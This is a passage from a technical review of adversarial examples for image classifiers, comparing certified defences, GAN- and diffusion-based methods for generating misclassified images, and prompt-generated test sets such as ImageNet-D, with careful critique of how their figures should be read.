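In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of each pixel depends on the other pixels, so the weights alone are no longer enough to find the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the combined effect of any pixel changes within the permitted range, and trained the network to keep this limit low. The strongest attack they tried caused an error of about 16%, and the certified limit was 35%, so the true worst-case error is between the two.

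Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, certified a deeper network. For each digit, they calculated a region that contains every output the network can give when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. The region is larger than necessary, but its simple shape makes it quick to check. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the region, no permitted change can alter the answer. The check failed for 5.82% of test digits, and an attack succeeded on 4.11%. The same attack raised the error of a network trained without this defence from 1.07% to 81.68%.

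These certificates cover only images very close to the test images. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) makes this point about verifiable defences in general. A 5 in a new handwriting can differ from every test image by far more than 0.1 in many pixels, and neither proof covers it. Even near a test image, the proof concerns only whether the answer can change, and Wong and Kolter point out that an answer that can't change may still be wrong. They also name attacks without a fixed pixel limit, such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition, as a problem for future work.

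### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit against each certified classifier, without added noise, and counted any wrong answer from the classifier as a success. People confirmed 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 88.8% of those made against Wong and Kolter's, far above the certified limits of 35.0% and 5.8%.

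The two percentages measure different things. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of test digits that an attacker can turn into errors, while the 88.8% is a share of generated digits that the classifier had already mislabelled. The procedure starts again after every failure, so the 88.8% would be the same whether one starting code in two led to an error or one in a thousand. The experiment shows that thousands of readable digits fool the certified classifiers, but it gives no error rate to compare with the 5.8%.

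As Song and colleagues say, the defences aren't broken, because their guarantees don't cover such images. A new certificate around one of the generated digits would not help either, because it would prove only that small changes to the digit don't change the wrong answer.

The digit 1 accounts for more than a third of the rejected images. Without it, the shares of confirmed images would be 90.8% and 92.3%. A plausible reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so most changes large enough to affect the classifier also turn it into another digit or a scribble. The digit 7 had the next lowest share of confirmed images, about 81% for both classifiers, and 8 had the highest, more than 96%.

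All five workers agreed on a label for only around half of the images, depending on the dataset, so many would not count in Brown and colleagues' contest, which requires a unanimous label.

A simpler way to beat a certified defence is to change the pixels of a real digit by more than the certificate allows. Song and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while keeping within a limit. With limits of 0.31 and 0.2, the attack succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time against the two defences. But the changes were easy to see. People shown an altered digit beside a real one correctly picked the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. They picked out the GAN's digits less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, but still far more than the 50% expected from guessing.

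Song and colleagues then turned to classifiers trained on PGD images with the correct labels, a defence known as adversarial training. One of them was the Madry network, a digit classifier from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The others sorted house numbers from the SVHN dataset and celebrity faces from CelebA, the latter into male and female. This time the search had to produce a particular wrong answer, chosen in advance:

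| Target classifier | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Confirmed by people, no noise | Confirmed by people, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column is again not directly comparable with the last two, because it gives the share of real images that an attack caused the classifier to misclassify. The table therefore doesn't show that the GAN search is eight times as effective as PGD on MNIST.

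Pixels in MNIST images are nearly all black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other removes most small changes. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that such rounding can protect as well as the Madry network does, and concludes that the network has not learned better features of digits. Rounding does not protect against a differently shaped 5, which a GAN can generate. The success of the GAN search on MNIST is therefore less surprising than the certificates might suggest, and it is weak evidence about defences for photographs of ordinary scenes.

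### Do the images fool other classifiers?

An attacker often can't see inside the target model. The attacker can still search with a surrogate model and hope that the images transfer. Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled the Madry network, removed those that people rejected, and ran other classifiers on the rest:

| Classifier | Accuracy on real digits | On GAN digits | On GAN digits with noise |
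|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the ordinary version of the Madry network labelled 95.1% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained version got all of them wrong. So most of these digits are hard for the adversarially trained network but not for classifiers in general. The other classifiers still made errors roughly five to ten times as often as on real digits, so the search finds images that are somewhat harder for every classifier tested.

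Noise made the images transfer better to all but one of the classifiers. But the noise is itself a pixel perturbation, and at up to 0.3 per pixel it exceeds the 0.1 that the certificates cover. The drop to 63.0% for Wong and Kolter's classifier therefore can't be attributed to the GAN alone.

### Retraining the generator against the classifier

Song and colleagues left the generator fixed and searched for a suitable code. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator instead. They trained an ordinary GAN that accepts a class label, then continued its training with an added loss that falls when the target classifier mislabels the images. The fine-tuned generator produces each image in a single pass, and many of these images fool the target classifier. They estimate that this is 400 to 2,000 times as fast as searching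 for a code for each image.

Realism and misclassification are conflicting goals for the generator. Dunn and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses, which give the direction in which each would change the generator. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, these directions became almost exactly opposite. The losses conflicted much less when they started with a trained GAN. They also reduced the incentive to make the classifier more confident once it was wrong, and used the misclassification loss in only a tenth of the training steps. Without that last restriction, nearly all the images fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic.

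People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that Wong and Kolter's certified classifier got wrong, compared with 90% for an undefended network. The images that fooled the more robust classifier were therefore less trustworthy, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

Dunn and colleagues also sampled images from their small GAN without fine-tuning it, keeping those whose predicted label differed from the intended one. These mismatches were much rarer than with fine-tuning, and people saw the intended digit in only 66% of them, which were therefore classifier errors. In the other third, the generator had drawn a different digit or an image that people could not read as the intended one.

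Fine-tuning made the generated digits only slightly less realistic, partly because they weren't very realistic to begin with. When people were shown ten digits, one of which was generated, they failed to pick it out about 50% of the time, compared with 53% before fine-tuning. If the generated digits were perfectly realistic, people would fail 90% of the time.

Dunn and colleagues also checked that the generator wasn't just making small changes to training images. They chose ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and measured the distance from each to every training image. Even in the closest match, at least one pixel differed by 0.838, more than eight times the 0.1 that Wong and Kolter's certificate covers.

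To show that the method scales, Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN on ImageNet against the classifier ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, ResNet-152 gave more than 99% of the generated images a label other than the intended one. The researchers collected no human labels for these images, so it is unknown how many of the mismatches were classifier errors. Getting even 10% of the images labelled as one chosen wrong class, such as "slug", typically took about 100 steps, and the Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. The fall may overstate the loss of quality, because the score depends on another classifier's confidence and on the spread of predicted classes, and the attack could reduce both directly.

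### Changing style and fine detail

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN, which offers more control than the earlier GANs. StyleGAN converts the latent code into a set of style variables for each layer. In a generator of bedrooms, the variables in the early layers set the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers determine the furniture, and those in the late layers set colours and materials. Separate noise inputs control small random details.

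The attack starts with an ordinary generated image and changes the style variables, the noise inputs or both. Each step changes every variable by a fixed amount in the direction that makes a wrong class more likely. The classifier's prediction usually changes after 2 to 10 steps. Because the starting image is realistic and the changes are few, the result tends to look similar to it, even when many pixels differ.

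Poursaeed and colleagues collected votes on 4,800 such images of ten kinds of scene, cars and cats, with three workers per image. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of them, 98.7% when the attack changed the style and 99.7% when it changed the noise. In a separate test, workers called 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images real. They did so for 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones, so the attack itself made the pictures only slightly less convincing. (Later studies of realism, with newer generators, are the subject of a separate section.)

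The label votes don't cover the faces in the same study. The search on faces was meant to make a classifier confuse men and women, and Poursaeed and colleagues describe women's faces becoming more masculine and men losing their beards. The classifier's new answer may therefore be right, as in the church-and-tower problem.

They argue that Song and colleagues' method lowers image quality by requiring two classifiers to disagree. That can't explain any flaws in the MNIST digits, because those searches gave the auxiliary classifier no weight.

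Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a certified ImageNet classifier that uses randomised smoothing. It labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that small changes won't alter the result. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based attack images and 21.7% on style-based ones. The certificate still holds for the changes it covers, but these images fall outside it, so Song and colleagues' more careful wording fits here too, although Poursaeed and colleagues describe the defence as broken.

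### Coarse and fine changes on ImageNet

A generator builds an image in layers, from the overall layout down to textures. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered the numbers that pass between BigGAN's layers. Changes in early layers affect large features such as the shape of a building, and changes in late layers affect edges and texture. A search over all the layers found changes that made a classifier label a picture of a volcano "goldfish". They darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and slightly altered the texture of the trees.

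The search allowed only tiny changes at first and gradually relaxed the limit until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. The larger the change needed, the more robust the classifier. The next table shows the average change for four ImageNet classifiers, two of which had received adversarial training against pixel changes. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs | Change needed in the first six layers | Change needed in the last six layers |
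|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.16% | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 89 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (Engstrom) | 57.90% | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training ("Fast") | 55.45% | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes and much less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the training discourages a classifier from using texture, so it relies more on large features, including unreliable ones such as the background. On MNIST, adversarial training didn't make the classifier less robust to coarse changes, which is another reason not to assume that findings about digits apply to photographs.

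This study also checked labels more carefully than most. It used only BigGAN images that the classifier labeled as intended before any alteration. Five people then judged each of these images, and the results include only those that a majority accepted. The same people also checked the altered version. With changes allowed in all layers, the search found a successful alteration for more than 80% of the accepted images for each of the four classifiers.

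In the first check, the judges saw about 192 unaltered images for each classifier and kind of change. They rejected about 53 of these, or 28%, although the classifier had given every one the intended label. Some rejections may be mistakes, because the judges had to recognise unfamiliar ImageNet classes, with a web search to help. Even so, a classifier's agreement with the intended label is a poor substitute for a human's.

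The 28% is far below the 99.2% of votes that matched in Poursaeed and colleagues' study, probably partly because the generators differ in breadth. A StyleGAN trained on bedrooms generates only bedrooms, while BigGAN covers 1,000 classes. The questions also differed. Poursaeed and colleagues' workers picked a label from a short list, so they could identify a distorted kitchen by elimination. Dunn and colleagues' judges had to decide whether the picture showed one named class, and could answer that it showed something else, was unclear or showed nothing meaningful.

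## How are diffusion models steered towards images that classifiers get wrong?

Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, and guidance can adjust the unfinished image at each step. Since 2023, researchers have used guidance to produce images that a chosen classifier gets wrong almost every time. In many of these images, the visible content has hardly changed, and the classifier errs because of a faint pattern in the pixels. Methods that change the content fool more classifiers but make it less certain that the intended label is still right.

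### How guidance works

Ordinary guidance makes a diffusion model follow its label or prompt. At each step, the denoising network predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with a label such as "mushroom" and once with no label. The difference between the two predictions gives a direction that makes the image more like a mushroom, and guidance moves the image further in that direction. Adversarial guidance also runs the classifier on the unfinished image, computes which small change would most raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class, and makes part of that change.

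Write x for the unfinished image, y for the intended class and ỹ for the wrong class. The aim is an image that is plausible, shows y and gets the label ỹ. If the intended label and the classifier's answer are independent once x is known, Bayes' rule makes the density of such images proportional to p(x) × p(y | x) × p(ỹ | x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose gradient gives the direction of each step:

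direction = ∇log p(x) + ω ∇log p(y | x) + s ∇log p(ỹ | x).

The first term steers generation towards plausible images of any kind, and the second towards images of the intended class. Both come from the denoising network. The third term comes from the classifier and steers generation towards images that the classifier mislabels. ω and s set the strength of the steering, and s = 0 gives ordinary guidance.

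*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) used this kind of guidance on an unmodified diffusion model and also adjusted the starting noise. After finishing an image, the procedure computes the change that would raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, adds it to the starting noise and runs all the steps again, for up to five rounds on ImageNet. Both forms of guidance left visible noise in the images when they were very strong.

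ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.8% of the resulting images. Far fewer fooled other classifiers. ResNet-152 mislabelled 20.5%, Inception-v3 14.9% and ViT-B 17.8%. ViT-B is a transformer, a network that relates patches of the image to one another, while ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A second version of AdvDiff pushes the image away from the intended class without choosing a wrong one. It raised the error rates of these three classifiers to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0%, but image quality fell. FID rose from 12.3 without adversarial guidance to 16.2 with a chosen wrong class and 22.8 with the second version.

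Dai and colleagues argue that diffusion models keep the intended class better than GANs do, because many small pushes disturb an image less than one large change to a short latent code. They asked 20 people to pick out digits that no longer showed the intended class. The participants flagged 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff digits and 425 of 1,000 digits from the GAN search. The GAN figure is surprisingly high, since Song and colleagues' own workers rejected only about 15% of the GAN digits made against the Madry network. Dai and colleagues' version of the GAN search may have worked less well, or people may flag more images when told to look for wrong ones.

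### Steering by other means

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs a small PGD attack on the image after each denoising step. The attack must change the image by less than the amount of noise the model handles at that step, so the limit tightens as the image becomes clearer. The next denoising step removes the more conspicuous traces of the attack. When the procedure starts from a photograph, a mask protects the main object, so most of the change is in the background.

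They tested the method on the adversarially trained face classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked, and report a success rate of 99.1% and an FID of 8.4, against 91.1% and 15.6 for the GAN search. The two success rates may not measure the same thing. Song and colleagues' workers confirmed exactly 91.1% of the faces found against this classifier, so the GAN figure looks like the share that people confirmed, while 99.1% appears to be based only on the classifier's answers.

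*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the prompt and keeps the sampling process the same. Stable Diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search keeps the starting noise fixed and adjusts the embedding of the class word, such as "cat", until ResNet-50 mislabels the generated image. A penalty can keep the embedding close to its original value, but Lin and colleagues found that this was often unnecessary when the search took few steps.

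They made 200 attempts in ten easily understood ImageNet classes, each starting from an image that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The search succeeded in 43.5% of attempts, compared with 20% when they altered the embedding of the whole prompt and 10% when they altered the starting noise. The successful images differ from the originals in colour, background, viewing angle and style, so this method changes content.

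To show that small shifts in the embedding preserve the class, Lin and colleagues moved it in a random direction and found that the object stayed recognisable. This only partly supports their claim, because the search moves the embedding in a direction chosen to change the classifier's answer, which is more likely than a random direction to change the object too.

Later methods raised the success rate. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) reports a 79% success rate for a search with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. Earlier diffusion methods had traded image quality against success, so *VENOM* (2025) combines momentum with a rule that adapts the guidance during sampling. The trade-off remains, and in *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) still saw room for more natural images.

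### Why guidance often adds a hidden perturbation

Classifier guidance works as the formula describes only if the classifier makes sensible predictions on noisy images, but most classifiers are trained on clean photographs. Dai and colleagues found that adversarial guidance had little effect in the early steps for this reason. By the time the image is clear enough to classify, its layout is largely settled and mainly fine detail can still change.

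According to Collins and colleagues, most natural images have very similar images around them that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. The denoising network pulls the image towards natural ones, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest image that the classifier mislabels. The result looks just like an ordinary mushroom but has a faint pattern that makes the classifier label it as something else. It is essentially an old-style adversarial example, except that the underlying picture is generated.

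Dai and colleagues' own data fit this account. They describe AdvDiff's changes as imperceptible, and on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, AdvDiff scored 0.96 and the GAN search 0.32. In their tests, DiffPure, a defence that adds some noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification, cut AdvDiff's success rate on ResNet-50 from 99.8% to 41.6%. They had argued that denoising removes noisy gradients during generation, but a second round of denoising evidently removed much more.

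Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a simpler defence, which averages ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image. A pattern that depends on the exact position of pixels should mostly fail on such copies. The defence reduced the success rate of plain guidance towards a random wrong class from 99.6% to 35.2%, and that of PGD on photographs from 99.4% to 14.5%.

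Surviving cropping and rotation doesn't prove that an image's content has changed, because pixel perturbations can survive them too. AutoAttack, a stronger set of pixel attacks, still succeeded on 79.4% of images. The timing also differed, because Collins and colleagues applied plain guidance only at noise levels of 200 or below, on a scale that starts at 1,000. By then, little except fine detail could change. Earlier guidance might have altered the content more.

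### How NatADiff changes the content

Collins and colleagues built NatADiff to generate images that cause errors like the ones classifiers make on real photographs. Misclassified photographs often contain something typical of the wrong class. In ImageNet-A, for example, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks "snowplow" and a snail with a dark shadow "cockroach". NatADiff changes adversarial guidance in three main ways.

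The first change gives the classifier a cleaner picture. At any point, the unfinished image x equals α times the clean image plus β times some noise, where α and β are known. If the network predicts the noise ε, the clean image is approximately

x̂ = (x − βε) / α.

For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a pixel of 0.7 with a predicted noise of 0.5 has an estimated clean value of (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5. The estimate is worse than a finished image, but an ordinary classifier can make some use of it. NatADiff therefore starts the classifier's guidance at noise level 700, when the image's content can still change.

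Next, NatADiff crops, rotates or otherwise transforms copies of the estimate, averages the classifier's scores over them and computes the gradient of the average. A hidden pattern contributes little because it raises the wrong class's score on only some copies, whereas a visible feature of that class raises it on most.

The last change uses the generator's own knowledge of both classes. To make a tiger that a classifier labels "toilet paper", NatADiff gives the denoising network two prompts, "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". With v₁ and v₂ for the directions towards the two prompts, the pull towards the intended class becomes

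(1 − μ) ω v₁ + μ ρ v₂.

Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, which gives the tiger prompt a weight of 6.0 and the combined prompt 1.5. They call this adversarial boundary guidance. It doesn't use the classifier, so there is no reason for its effect to be specific to a particular classifier.

Such interventions can degrade the image, so for part of the process NatADiff runs each step five times, adding noise back between repeats. Generating an image takes 103 seconds on average, compared with 13.5 for plain guidance.

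### Success, transfer and FID

The next table covers images generated to fool ResNet-50. "Similar" means the wrong class was the one whose name is closest to the intended class according to CLIP, and "random" means it was drawn at random. The third column gives the mean error of eight other classifiers, four of them transformers and two adversarially trained.

| Images | Errors of ResNet-50 | Mean errors of eight others | FID to ImageNet validation | FID to ImageNet-A |
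|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD on photographs | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| Plain guidance, random | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff fooled ResNet-50 slightly less often than plain guidance did, but its images transferred much better to other classifiers. It fooled the two adversarially trained classifiers about as often as the ordinary ones. ViT-H, the largest classifier tested, was the hardest to fool, with errors on 36.8% of the random-class images and 45.3% of the similar-class ones. Averaging over transformed copies of each image did little to protect ResNet-50, whose errors on the random-class images fell from 96.9% to 85.7%. Some of this resistance is expected, because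 NatADiff also averaged over transformations while making the images. DiffPure is a more independent test, and it reduced the errors to 56.3%, still well above the 35.0% for plain guidance.

Boundary guidance accounts for only a small part of the improved transfer. When Collins and colleagues turned it off (μ = 0), the mean error of the eight other classifiers was 46.7%, which is 15 points higher than with plain guidance. Raising μ to 0.2 added 5 points. Removing the transformations while keeping μ at 0.2 lowered the error to 42.4%, so the transformations contribute more than boundary guidance.

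Much of the apparent transfer in the table may have nothing to do with guidance. Hidden perturbations rarely transfer, as the PGD row shows. If plain guidance adds little more than a hidden perturbation, most of the 31.4% must come from somewhere else, most likely from Stable Diffusion itself. It may draw the wrong thing, or draw the right thing in a way that is hard to classify. Unguided images from the same generator would therefore be a better baseline than the 5.7% for photographs.

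A smaller experiment supports this. When NatADiff targeted ViT-H with its weakest classifier guidance, ViT-H mislabelled 30% of 50 images and the other classifiers mislabelled 28.5% on average, so being the target made almost no difference. A fair estimate of NatADiff's transfer is probably its difference of about 20 points from plain guidance, not the full 51.8%.

The FID columns are also hard to interpret. Real photographs score higher (worse) against the validation set than images made with plain guidance, which again shows that FID doesn't measure realism. FID also rises when the image sets are small. For example, NatADiff scored 66.5 with 2,000 images and about 201 with 150. Differences in set size, and in how often each class appears, may explain the photographs' high score.

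Collins and colleagues conclude from the last column that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more than those from plain guidance do. The scores support this for random wrong classes (77.3 against 92.4, where lower means closer to ImageNet-A) but not for similar wrong classes (95.9 against 92.7), even though the version with similar classes transfers best. Resembling ImageNet-A and fooling many classifiers therefore don't always go together. A method can also score low without producing natural kinds of errors. DiffAttack, which adds small changes to photographs through a diffusion model, scored 76.8, slightly better than NatADiff.

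A high transfer rate can also result from poor image quality. When NatADiff targeted random wrong classes against ViT-H, the other classifiers mislabelled 70.0% of the images on average. However, FID to the validation set rose to 88.0, and Collins and colleagues found visible artefacts, which they say inflate the success rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list eighteen papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers, and call this literature mature. But the diffusion models are ageing, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 dating from 2022. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers generally label images from newer generators more accurately. If some of NatADiff's transfer comes from the generator's own mistakes, its images should transfer less well when made with a newer generator.

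### Does a mixed image still have one correct label?

If NatADiff generates a tiger with a pale, papery texture, people would still call it a tiger, so a classifier that answers "toilet paper" is wrong. But if the image shows a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper, both labels are correct, as with the swimming trunks draped over a bench.

Stronger boundary guidance makes such double labels more common. As Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the mean error of the eight other classifiers rose from 46.7% to 65.9%. But some of the images contained both objects, and in others the wrong class replaced the intended one. Both kinds still count as successes, so the success rate rises even as the images become less useful. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 partly by looking at the images and partly because it gave the lowest FID to ImageNet-A.

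Twenty-two people then viewed 60 of the images made against ResNet-50. They reported the intended class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. This is good evidence that most of the images still show what they should. It doesn't settle whether some images deserve both labels, because people couldn't answer "both". Someone looking at the tiger beside the toilet paper would probably have answered "tiger". Asking about each class separately would have identified such images.

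The study also covered only 148 easily recognised classes, since untrained people can't reliably tell similar breeds of dog apart, for example. The excluded classes are the ones where choosing a similar wrong class causes the most trouble. If the prompt names two terriers that look nearly alike, the generator may well draw the wrong one, and neither the intended label nor an ordinary viewer's judgement can confirm which it drew. NatADiff's highest transfer rate for ResNet-50, 64.3%, comes from similar pairs, so it depends partly on labels that nobody has checked.

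### Misclassified images without guidance

A diffusion model can also produce such images without steering. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) trained a model on adversarially perturbed handwritten digits that kept their original labels. The model learned the perturbations as if they were a normal feature of handwriting, so even with ordinary sampling it generated new digits, most of which the classifier mislabelled. When only part of the training data was perturbed, the classifier's accuracy on the generated digits fell roughly in proportion to that part.

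Errors on unguided samples are therefore not necessarily natural, and a high error rate on a generator's ordinary output may come from its training data. Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, obtained a related effect by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a few ImageNet classes. Classifier accuracy collapsed for some classes and hardly changed for others.

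## Can text prompts alone expose failures, and do the failures recur in photographs?

Text prompts don't require access to a generator's latent codes or denoising steps, as GAN searches and adversarial guidance do. Anyone can ask for a bench in a swimming pool and run a classifier on the result. Classifiers label most of these unusual images correctly, but researchers who tried enough prompts have found thousands that several classifiers get wrong. A few of them then looked for the same errors in photographs and found that some recurred, often at very different rates, while others didn't appear.

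### How ImageNet-D selects its images

Zhang and colleagues started from the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of objects against deliberately varied backgrounds. They paired each class with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, making 61,811 pairs. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using three prompt patterns, as in "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather".

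Before any selection, these images were easy for CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify. It gave the intended label to 95.8% of the images with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% of those with unusual textures and 93.8% of those with unusual materials, compared with 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

That comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same classes, and Zhang and colleagues don't state which ImageNet classes they used. They probably used the same 113, because a standard ResNet-50 scored 65.8% on their ImageNet photographs but usually scores about 76% on all 1,000 classes. ObjectNet gives a fairer comparison because it contains all 113 classes. CLIP scored 66.9% there, so real objects in unusual settings were much harder for it to classify than generated ones.

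To get a difficult test set, Zhang and colleagues kept an image only if four surrogate models all failed to give the intended label. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was a ResNet-50. CLIP's "swimming trunks" label for the bench in the pool is therefore one of the errors that put the picture in the set.

An image can also pass this filter because Stable Diffusion drew the wrong object. Graduate students first removed images that were invalid, unclear or showed more than one class. Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered two questions about each remaining image: whether they could recognise the named object in it, and whether the pictured object could be used as the named one. A yes to either question was enough to accept the image as showing the named object. Each task of up to 20 images contained four hidden checks: an easy image of the named object, an image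 of something else, and two images that each appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed any of these checks.

The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the images. If about 9% of the labels are therefore doubtful, a classifier's true accuracy could be at most nine points higher than its score. The questions also made agreement easier by naming the expected object, since people accept a suggested label more readily than they would think of it themselves.

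The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models on ImageNet-D, and all of them did much worse than on ImageNet. They also applied the same filter to ImageNet's own photographs, keeping only those that the surrogates all got wrong, and tested three of the models on the result:

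| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs that the surrogates got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.9% | 11.09% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% | 41.43% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 65.22% |

The last column shows that real photographs chosen in the same way were even harder than the generated images. Some of those photographs may have wrong or ambiguous labels, which would lower their scores further. Even so, the fall from 68% to 22% is not evidence that generated images are unusually hard, because the filter alone causes a larger fall on photographs.

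Suppose, for example, that a new classifier gets 6% of 100,000 generated images wrong, and the surrogates all fail on 4,000 of them. If the new classifier's errors were unrelated to the surrogates' errors, it would get about 240 of the 4,000 wrong and score 94% on this selected set. If it shared most of their errors and got 3,200 wrong, it would score 20%. Its error rate on all the images is 6% in both cases. Accuracy on the selected set therefore measures how well errors transfer from the surrogates to the new classifier, not how often the new classifier fails overall.

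The score also depends on how strict the filter is. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, the accuracy of the tested models kept falling, though more slowly after four. Images that more surrogates get wrong are also harder for other models, so no particular number of surrogates gives a definitive accuracy on difficult images.

The size of the pool from which ImageNet-D was selected better shows how rare its images are. For a separate training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had labelled correctly. If those images came from the same pool, ImageNet-D makes up at most about 4% of it.

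The failures transfer to ResNet-101, which had no part in choosing the images but got 87% of them wrong. They therefore don't depend on the quirks of one network, unlike the failures on most of the GAN digits made against the Madry network. The shared errors could come from something unusual about the scenes or about the way Stable Diffusion draws them.

### Two possible answers for vision-language models

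LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Free text is hard to score against a list of classes, so Zhang and colleagues had these models choose, for each image, between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. For the bench, the choice would be between "bench" and "swimming trunks".

Guessing would get half of such questions right, so LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than chance. On images with unusual materials it scored 36.28%, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the correct one. LLaVA probably inherits some of these errors from CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates, which it uses to process images.

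MiniGPT-4's drop of 16.81 points can't be compared directly with ResNet-101's drop of 55 points, because MiniGPT-4 chose between two options and could score about 50% by guessing. If it recognized the object in some images and guessed on the rest, its score of 88.77% would mean that it recognized about 78% of the ImageNet photographs, and its score of 71.96% that it recognized about 44% of the ImageNet-D images, a drop of 34 points. The options also included the right answer, which the model might not have produced on its own. The figures therefore don't show that vision-language models are more robust than ordinary classifiers.

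LLaVA's successors did much better than LLaVA, though not clearly better than MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.95%, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 72.9% with a smaller language model and 64.76% with a larger one. These models all date from 2023 or early 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the vision-language models of 2026.

### Searching for descriptions that cause errors

Zhang and colleagues chose their backgrounds in advance, whereas Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, derived their descriptions from the classifier's errors. They started with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and had Google's generator Imagen produce images until a ResNet-50 had labelled 20 of them "bee". A captioning model then described the misclassified images in short sentences, such as "it is on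 a yellow flower" and "the background is green". Wiles and colleagues added these sentences to the prompt, generated new images and measured the error rate again. Finally, they dropped words to find the shortest description that still caused the error.

With the plain prompt, ResNet-50 labelled 0.0014% of the fly images "bee". When the prompt put the fly on a flower, this rose to 0.72%, about 500 times the rate. It labelled 0.00047% of the crayfish images "chainlink fence" with the plain prompt and 1.73% when the prompt put the crayfish in a net, about 3,700 times the rate. Even with the flower and net prompts, the classifier avoided these particular errors on more than 98% of the images.

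Errors with the plain prompts were so rare that it took 9.1 million images to find 20 Persian cats labelled "snow leopard". ResNet-50 made a serious error of any kind on 0.11% of the generated Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish, compared with 16%, 8% and 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of the same classes. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates more typical examples than the photographs show, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues later found the same for newer generators.

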